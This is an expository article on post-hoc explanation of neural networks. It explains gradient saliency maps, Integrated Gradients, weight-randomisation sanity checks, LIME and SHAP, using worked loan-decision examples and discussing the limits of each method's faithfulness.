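# Explaining Neural Networks After Training: The Limits of Feature Attribution and Probing

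## What it means to explain a model after training

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, computed after training and without changing how the model was trained. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers set automatically during training. Reading those numbers does not reveal why a bank's network turned down an applicant or why a hospital's network flagged an X-ray. Researchers have developed methods to extract a readable account from the finished network, and insurers and lenders already use them. Whether these accounts accurately describe the networks has long been disputed.

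### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns an output $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the network's adjustable numbers. For a loan model, $x$ might hold an applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, and the output might be a score, with the loan approved if the score is above zero. The network computes in layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum and passes the result on. An internal layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input.

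An untrained network has random weights, and its scores are useless. To train it, engineers collect $n$ past applications $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for which they know the right answer $y_i$ (the borrower repaid, or did not). They also choose a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. The average loss over the examples is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

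Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, so the procedure moves all the weights a small step the other way,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It then computes the gradient again at the new weights and repeats, often many thousands of times. Language models commonly get their weights in the same way, with the next word or word fragment of a text as the right answer. At some point the engineers stop. The weights no longer change, and the function they define is what a post-hoc method has to describe.

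The loss $L$ depends only on the network's outputs and the right answers, so being easier to explain does not lower a network's loss. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, even if one computes its scores mainly from income and the other mainly from postcode.

### Explaining afterwards, or designing for explanation

Post-hoc explanations take two main forms. Feature attribution scores how much each part of one input contributed to the output. For a refused applicant, for example, income might score −1.2 and debts −0.3. Probing trains a small classifier on the network's activations to test whether they carry information about some property, such as whether the applicant is self-employed.

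The alternative is to design the model so that the explanation is part of it. In a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, the path an applicant takes is both the computation and the explanation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe two camps with seemingly incompatible beliefs. One holds that only models designed to be explainable can be explained. The other holds that black boxes, models too complicated for anyone to follow, can also be explained, though this may be hard.

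The arguments for post-hoc explanation are largely practical. It doesn't require a specially designed model, so it can still be used after a model has failed and a court wants to know why. It also suits banks, which already assess a model's quality after it is built. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out that post-hoc explanation cannot reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the model.

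Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, replies that interpretable models are often no less accurate. On structured data with meaningful fields, simple models tend to do about as well as complex ones. For example, a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The argument also applies easily to loan applications. Rudin grants that deep networks have a large lead on images, where interpretability is also harder to define, but still expects some forms of it to be possible there without losing accuracy.

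A design that looks interpretable can also be misleading. Many language networks contain attention, a step that takes a weighted sum of internal representations, one for each word, and researchers read the weights as a ranking of the words by importance. But earlier layers may already have mixed information between words, so a large weight at one position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that should be tested in the same way as post-hoc methods.

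### Faithfulness and plausibility

A test of an explanation must specify which property it measures, and Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if engineers train a second network to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote, its output will read well, but nothing in that training makes it match the computation it is supposed to describe.

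Their most instructive example is an imaginary system that highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer. Researchers who measured only users' performance would therefore recommend the system.

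Asking people to grade explanations doesn't show whether the explanations are true either, because graders would already need to know how the network reached its prediction. Their grades measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation for it. This may be worse than giving the judge no explanation.

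Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing an explanation's plausibility from its fidelity to the model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), changes to training that made explanations more plausible did not improve their fidelity as consistently. One change made a model more robust to misleading shortcuts but lowered the fidelity of its explanations.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not explicitly use race. Because both features correlate with race in the data, a second model based on race could closely match the first model's predictions. An explanation based on the second model would wrongly attribute the first model's predictions about defendants to their race.

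Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong" because one that matched the original model completely would be the original model, and nobody would need both. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly hold that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. But they conclude that calling a method "faithful" or "unfaithful" is of little use, since a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method. Researchers should instead ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. For example, attribution scores for a loan model might be good for salaried applicants but worthless for self-employed ones.

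However, an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "Raising this applicant's income would raise the score" omits almost everything about the network and may still be true. Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves models, built to stand in for the network on every input. It also raises a practical problem, which the graded view helps with only if someone can measure each explanation's grade. If one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which, a reader has no good reason to rely on any particular one.

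### Agreement and validity

Researchers can test an explanation of a model only if it has consequences that could turn out false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this requirement from the philosophy of science, where one account of causal explanation treats an explanation as a set of claims about what would happen if something were different. Researchers test such claims with an intervention, a deliberate change to an input, an activation or a weight to see how the output responds.

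In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) build a definition of faithfulness on this idea. They work at Guide Labs, which trains models designed to be explained, so they have a stake in the comparison with post-hoc methods. Their definition also applies to their own models. It is relative to a stated family of interventions and tolerance $\xi$, and has two conditions.

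- **Agreement**: the explanation correctly predicts the effect of each intervention, within the tolerance. If $\Delta s$ is the change in the model's score when someone carries out the intervention, and $\widehat{\Delta s}$ is the change that the explanation implies beforehand, then $|\Delta s - \widehat{\Delta s}| \le \xi$.
- **Validity**: the intervention puts the model in a state that its training prepared it for.

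Loan refusals illustrate both, because US law requires lenders to give reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes the line "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In 2025 the bureau withdrew its guidance on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms, but the duty remains in force, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

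Suppose an applicant who earns $30,000 a year scores −0.5 and is refused, with the explanation that income mattered. This explanation predicts only that some change in income would move the score by some amount. The law requires no more detail, since a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An attribution score is easier to test. Suppose it puts income's contribution at −1.2, relative to an income of $60,000. If the bank changes only the income field to $60,000 and runs the model again, the score should rise by about 1.2, to 0.7, and the application should pass. With a tolerance of 0.2, a rise of 1.1 counts as agreement but a rise of 0.1 does not. If the score rises by only 0.1, the network may have been relying on postcode, which correlates with income in the training data.

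The score might also have risen so little because the changed application contradicts itself. Suppose the application also lists debt payments of $1,000 a month and, in a separate field, the share of income that goes on debt, which is 40 per cent. At $60,000 a year, that share should be 20 per cent. If the bank changes only the income field, the two figures no longer agree, and no borrower in the training data submitted an application like that. The network still returns a score, because it accepts any numbers, but gradient descent never adjusted its weights to make scores sensible for such records. The small rise might mean that income hardly matters, or it might only reflect how this network happens to respond to contradictory records. The changed application must therefore resemble those in the training data.

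The bank can fix the contradiction by correcting the debt share too. The application is then ordinary, but two fields have changed, and the explanation has to predict their joint effect. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as changing income.

Joint effects can make the credit an explanation assigns to a feature differ from the effect of changing that feature, even when every changed application is realistic. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise a model's log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. One method that lenders might use splits the joint effect equally, so history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.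 Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that entry were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Whether the scores of 2 and 2 are faithful depends on what they are used to predict. They give the exact effect of changing both factors at once, but are off by 2 when only one changes. Shanklin and colleagues infer that requiring an explanation to be accurate is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model. The Guide Labs definition accommodates this by defining faithfulness relative to a family of interventions, but it does not specify which family should matter to a refused applicant.

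### What "cannot guarantee" means

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs accept that each post-hoc method can in principle succeed. They object that standard training optimises only prediction, so nothing in it ensures agreement or validity for an explanation computed afterwards.

Restricting a model's form before training can guarantee that an explanation agrees with the model. Suppose engineers decide in advance that the loan score must be a weighted sum of the fields, $s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. Changing income by an amount $d$, with the other fields held fixed, then changes the score by exactly $w_{\text{income}}\,d$, whatever weights gradient descent finds. An explanation that multiplies the weight by the change therefore satisfies agreement with no error. An unrestricted network might happen to behave like a weighted sum around a particular applicant, and the same kind of explanation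 would then be just as accurate, but this would depend on which function training produced.

A bank can test a post-hoc explanation of its lending model by changing an application, keeping it realistic, and comparing the new score with the one predicted from the explanation. Every such test is evidence, but only about the cases the bank tried, and the next applicant may fall outside them. In their position paper on the two paradigms, Madsen and colleagues argue that without guarantees nobody could know that a faithful post-hoc method had arrived, which seems too strong given such tests. They accept post-hoc explanations where there is another way to check them, as in drug discovery, where a laboratory experiment can test the hypothesis that an explanation suggests. An applicant who receives a list of reasons for a refusal usually cannot run the lender's model again to test them.

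## Scores computed from gradients

One way to score a feature is to measure how quickly the output changes as the feature changes. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss responds to each weight. The same procedure, applied to the trained network with its weights fixed, computes how the output responds to each input. One backward pass scores every pixel of an image, so these methods require little computation.

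### From a network to a map

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. Such a network takes a list of pixel values and computes one number for each class, the class's logit. A last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To find out why the network labelled a photo "junco" (a small bird), a researcher picks the junco logit $S(x)$ and differentiates it with respect to each pixel value $x_i$:

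$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The researcher then draws these numbers as an image called a saliency map, in which bright areas mark the pixels with steep gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented such maps and used them to help cut objects out of photos. Some maps show only the size of each gradient, while others use two colours to show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. This choice later affected whether one popular method seemed to pass a test.

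For a loan model that is a weighted sum of its fields, the gradient for each field is its weight, so the method explains the model exactly. But a gradient is a rate, such as score per dollar of income or score per year in the job, and rates in different units are not comparable. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the field's value, which gives an amount in units of score.

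Two other variants are meant to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their maps. Grad-CAM applies to networks that scan an image with small filters. It takes gradients with respect to the last filter layer's activations instead of the pixels, then uses them to weight those activations and produce a coarse map of the regions that favour the class.

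### Small changes and large ones

A gradient describes the response to an infinitely small change. People usually want to know what would happen without a feature, or with a very different value. If the inputs change by amounts $\delta_i$, the gradients imply that

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \sum_i g_i(x)\,\delta_i,$$

and this is accurate only if the model is nearly linear over the change. Suppose the gradient for an applicant's income is 0.00004 per dollar. An extra $30,000 should then raise the score by 1.2. If the score stops responding to income after the first $5,000, it will rise by only 0.2, even though the gradient was correct.

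Ordinary training doesn't keep a network nearly linear over such distances, because functions with very different slopes can produce the same outputs at the training examples. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs therefore object that feature attribution often measures local sensitivity, which may differ from the effect of a change that people care about. How much the two differ in a given network is an empirical question. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) criticizes gradient maps but cites earlier experiments in which gradient scores were informative about a model's response to larger changes.

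The gap is easiest to see in a tiny network from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

For example, $x_1$ could represent an applicant's savings and $x_2$ a guarantor, either of which is enough for the maximum score. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. The output has saturated, so both gradients are 0: a slight change to either input leaves the sum above 1. But the output would fall to 0 if the applicant had neither savings nor a guarantor, so it would be wrong to conclude from the zero gradients that neither input matters.

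Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which handles this case better. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the features being absent, such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change in the input:

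$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of zero, the line in the example passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each input gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and for Integrated Gradients it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

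| Change from $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ | Actual fall in output | Fall implied by the gradients | Fall implied by adding up Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Completeness covers only the last row. No pair of scores can match all three rows, because matching the single removals would require both scores to be 0, and they would then not add up to 1. Shanklin and colleagues' example of credit history and credit use is the reverse case, where changing either factor alone removed the whole joint effect. Equal scores for the two factors look the same in both cases, so an applicant can't tell from the scores alone which one applies.

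Integrated Gradients can also give a score of 0 to an input whose removal would reduce the output to 0. An example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, again with a zero baseline. Because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line, it gets the full score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. But setting $x_2$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to compare their method with one that splits the credit equally, and concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

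The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the savings example is an applicant with savings but no guarantor, the output is 1 all along the line and both scores are 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, mainly argues that every such score depends on choices like the baseline and the path, and that researchers should therefore report those choices. The survey also cites a theorem that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

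A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5 per cent, and they recommend checking that the scores add up as completeness requires. With only three points in the savings example, at $\alpha$ = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0. Each input then gets 0.33, and the total of 0.67 fails the check, so the program needs more points. The check catches errors in the arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether the scores answer the user's question.

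Scores can be useful even if they don't match the effect of removing an input. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in the network's design that made it treat those atoms alike. To help find the flaw, the scores only had to give someone a reason to inspect the network.

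### Scrambling the weights

Nobody knows the correct map for a trained network, and researchers had often judged methods by how sensible their maps looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. They computed a map from a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers and computed the map again for the same image. The random network has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't be showing what the original network learned in training.

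They scrambled the weights cumulatively, from the layer nearest the output down, and also one layer at a time. The networks included Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photos, and smaller networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The results fell into three groups.

- Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially.
- Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's.
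- Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. A junco's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once.

A companion test trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The network reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

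Adebayo and colleagues compare the unchanged maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. They also show how an untrained network can produce outlines. In a network with one small filter and random weights, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky and changes at the edge of a bird, so the bird's outline appears in the map. A viewer could easily take the outline as evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

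### How to compare two maps

The test needs a measure of how similar two maps are. An early version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), ranked the pixels of each map by the size of their scores, ignoring signs, and computed the correlation between the rankings. Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop Integrated Gradients, objected to this measure in *A Note about* (2018). They point out that nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all of those pixels a score of 0, whatever the weights are. Two maps with so many zeros in the same places will look highly correlated even if their other scores are unrelated.

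When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it dropped to 0. Their reply covers only Integrated Gradients on MNIST, and they say it doesn't show that the method is trustworthy. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations both with and without signs, so its verdict on Integrated Gradients is mixed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to scrambled weights.

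This doesn't vindicate Guided Backpropagation, which had also failed on other measures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend it on different grounds. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map may reasonably highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. To separate the two, they built tasks in which the trained network had to use only part of the image. In one task, each image joined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

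So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the weights, at least on tasks like these, contrary to the idea that it ignores the model. But on ordinary photos of single objects, its map still looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common similarity measure, SSIM, contains the factor

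$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about 0, so their similarity is close to 0 and they look like an excellent result. A method can therefore improve its score by being noisier, and plain gradients are often noisy.

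Their other objection is that scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to a face and weakly to a lake, and random weights above them tend to preserve the difference. Suppose a unit receives two equally large groups of positive activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, and the random weights happen to give the strong group a positive total. They prove that the weak group's total then has at most about a 3 per cent chance of being at least as large. In one network with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, scrambling a single layer left the logits strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map ought to have stayed similar too.

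Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured how much the network's output dropped. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) did better on this test than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. However, several of the researchers had helped develop LRP, and blurring tests have problems too. The researchers' point about lower layers is persuasive when only the top layers are randomized, but it does less to explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed even when every layer was randomized.

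They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, and recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check. That is fair, because a map that stays the same when the weights change can't show what a network learned from a given task, but a map that changes may just be noise. Researchers still run the test on new methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used it to check the maps from an image classifier and reported large changes after scrambling all of the classifier's blocks.

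### Same predictions, different gradients

Even a map that depends on the weights may depend on something other than the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret show this with a short calculation. Softmax turns the logits $f_i(x)$ into probabilities

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_i(x)$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i(x)$ to $\nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. For example, a lender's network might have one logit for approval and one for refusal. If an engineer adds 100 times the applicant's age to both, the network makes the same decisions as before, but the gradient of the approval logit with respect to age rises by 100. A gradient map of that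 logit might then suggest that age dominates the decision.

Differentiating a probability, the difference between two logits, or the loss avoids this problem because $g$ cancels there too. However, Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny, rapid ripple can still distort the gradient of the loss. Adding $0.001\sin(100{,}000\,x_i)$ to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 100. Integrated Gradients is much less vulnerable because the ripple's ups and downs cancel along the line from the baseline, so the score for $x_i$ changes by at most 0.002.

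These constructions show that a network's predictions don't determine its gradient maps. They don't show that ordinary training produces such networks, and the maps of ordinary networks do tend to pick out recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits can be read as an implicit model of what images in each class look like. The gradient of the junco logit then points towards changes that would make the image a more typical junco picture, which may differ from whatever the network uses to tell juncos from other birds.

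To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, with an extra term in the loss that brought the implicit model closer to the real images. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 per cent, but the gradients became better at identifying unimportant pixels, those the researchers could replace with the image's average colour without losing much accuracy. Penalising large gradients had a similar benefit. When the researchers used gradients from these altered networks to choose which pixels to replace in images given to the ordinary network, the choices were better than those based on the ordinary network's own gradients.

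So the map that did best on one network came from a different network. A clear map, or even one that does well on such a test, is therefore risky evidence about the particular network being explained, since much of its quality may come from regularities in the images. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients where they can, and otherwise to use them only with networks trained in one of these two ways.

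## Scores computed by removing parts of the input

A gradient estimates how the output responds to a slight change in an input. A more direct way to find out what part of an input does is to take it away and run the model again. Occlusion does this one part at a time. A researcher covers a patch of a photo with a grey square, or replaces one word of a sentence, and records how far the output falls:

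$$\alpha_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ replaced. Repeating this for every part gives a full set of scores. The method needs no gradients, so it works on any model that someone can run.

Each occlusion score measures exactly how the output changes when one part alone is replaced in a particular way, but it can miss the combined effect of several parts. In the earlier example, where either savings or a guarantor is enough for the maximum loan score, removing only one of them leaves the output at 1, so both get an occlusion score of 0. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, address this by removing many combinations of parts.

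### LIME: fitting a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes thousands of copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and runs the model on all of them. It removes an image patch by turning it grey.

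Next, LIME fits a simple model $g$ to the results. Each copy has a list $z'$ of ones and zeros that records which parts are on, and $g$ has to predict the original model's output $f(z)$ from that list. The fitted model is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The first term is the prediction error, weighted by $\pi_x(z)$. These weights shrink as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original input grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$, so the fit depends mostly on copies that resemble the original. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity in $g$, which is usually a weighted sum with at most, say, ten non-zero weights. The weights in this sum are the scores.

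Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, some behaviour doesn't depend on the chosen parts, so a list of present and absent patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photos "retro". Second, the model may be too non-linear near the input for any weighted sum to fit. They suggest reporting how well $g$ fits the altered copies, which would expose the second problem. But a good fit only shows that $g$ matches the model on photos with some patches greyed out.

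### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP borrows its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Starting with nothing known, reveal the features one by one and credit each with the change in output when it appears. The credit depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For $d$ features forming the set $D$, this comes to

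$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change that feature $i$ makes when the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order.

Whichever of savings and a guarantor is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. Credit history and credit use raised the log-odds of default by 4 only in combination, so the whole effect goes to whichever is added second. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 2.

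Lundberg and Lee prove that, once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores satisfy completeness, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes its contribution larger or leaves it the same in every combination. They also show that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and weights each combination by

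$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With four features, each combination of one or three features gets a weight of 1/4, and each combination of two gets 1/8. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, which forces the scores to add up exactly. This version is called Kernel SHAP.

Computing these scores exactly is hard because there are so many combinations of features. Each feature is either known or unknown, so $d$ features give $2^d$ sets: 1,024 for ten features, over a million for twenty and over a billion for thirty. Fast exact methods exist for linear models and decision trees. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier exact methods for neural networks had to go through every set.

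Most users therefore estimate the values from a sample. Drawing orders at random gives the right answer on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Researchers are still developing new estimators, such as the one proposed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026). Boetius and colleagues instead computed guaranteed upper and lower limits on the values. Their program groups the sets, bounds how much a feature could change the output within each group, and splits groups until the limits are tight enough. It handles much larger problems than earlier exact methods, though its running time can still grow exponentially. These limits can show whether an estimate is close to the true Shapley value, but not whether $v$ was a sensible choice.

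### What replaces a missing feature

Most models can't run with a blank in the input, so computing $v(S)$ requires a replacement value for each missing feature. Lundberg and Lee's theorem doesn't specify how to choose these values, and each common choice has a weakness. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) points out that SHAP's guarantees apply only after an analyst has chosen the features, the rule for missing ones and the background data.

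| Replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero may be a meaningful value, such as a black pixel or no income |
| The average value in the data | The average may never occur, or may itself be informative |
| A random value from the feature's range | Rare values appear as often as common ones |
| Values from randomly chosen records | They may contradict the features that stay |
| Values likely to accompany the known features | Someone has to estimate what is likely |
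| A mask token, a symbol for a hidden word | The model may not have learned what the symbol means |

The choice of replacement value can determine whether a feature seems to matter at all. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model that predicts a lower output for men. If the data code men as 0, replacing a man's gender with zero changes nothing and gender scores 0. If the data code men as 1, the same replacement turns him into a woman and gender scores −10, even though the model and the man are the same. Using the average avoids this dependence on coding, but the average corresponds to someone who is half male and half female.

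Values drawn from real records can form combinations that do not occur, even though each value does. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person whose marital status is "never married" could receive the relationship "husband" from someone else's record. In malware detection, removing one feature of a program may leave a description that no working program could match.

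Training didn't prepare the model for such inputs, just as it didn't prepare it for the loan application with contradictory debt figures. If the output drops when a word is replaced with a row of zeros, the word may have mattered, or the zeros may have disrupted the computation, and we can't tell which from the drop alone. This is the main objection Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs make to SHAP and occlusion, and they train their own model on masked text so that masked inputs resemble its training data.

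### Two fields that always match

Missing values can instead be drawn to fit the known ones, but this causes a different problem. Suppose a lender stores each applicant's income twice, as an annual figure $x_1$ and a monthly figure $x_2$. After rescaling, half of the applicants have $(1, 1)$ and half have $(-1, -1)$, so both fields average 0. The model uses only the annual figure, and its output is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. An applicant with $(1, 1)$ wants to know what produced the score of 1.

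Conditional replacement draws the missing field from applicants who match on the known one. Independent replacement draws it from all applicants. The average outputs are:

| Known fields | Conditional replacement | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Annual only | 1 | 1 |
| Monthly only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ in the third row. Under conditional replacement, knowing the monthly figure reveals the annual one, so the expected output is already 1. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

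$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.5.$$

Under independent replacement, the monthly figure never changes the output, so $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 0$.

The conditional scores give half the credit to a field the model ignores. If the lender changed only the monthly figure, the output would stay the same, so a score of 0.5 fails agreement for that change. The independent scores satisfy agreement here, but computing them breaks validity because the lender has to run the model on $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, values no applicant has ever had.

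The violation looks harmless here because the formula is known. A second model, $f(x_1, x_2) = 6x_1 - 5x_2$, gives every real applicant the same score as the first, so training on these applicants can't favour either model. Independent replacement now gives the annual figure a score of 6 and the monthly figure a score of −5. Those scores correctly describe the second model, and they would matter if a clerk mistyped one of the fields, but they depend entirely on behaviour that the training data never tested. The conditional scores remain 0.5 and 0.5.

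Realistic changes move both fields together, so testing them can't show which division is better. The two scores in each pair add up to 1, which means all the pairs predict the effect of such a change equally well.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for independent replacement using a version of the income example with values of 0 and 1. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional replacement and treated independence as a simplifying assumption. Janzing and colleagues think the simplification is the right definition, because a model's inputs are entries in a computer, and someone can change one entry without changing the others, however the features are related in the outside world. They worried that making SHAP's conditional estimates more accurate was making its explanations worse.

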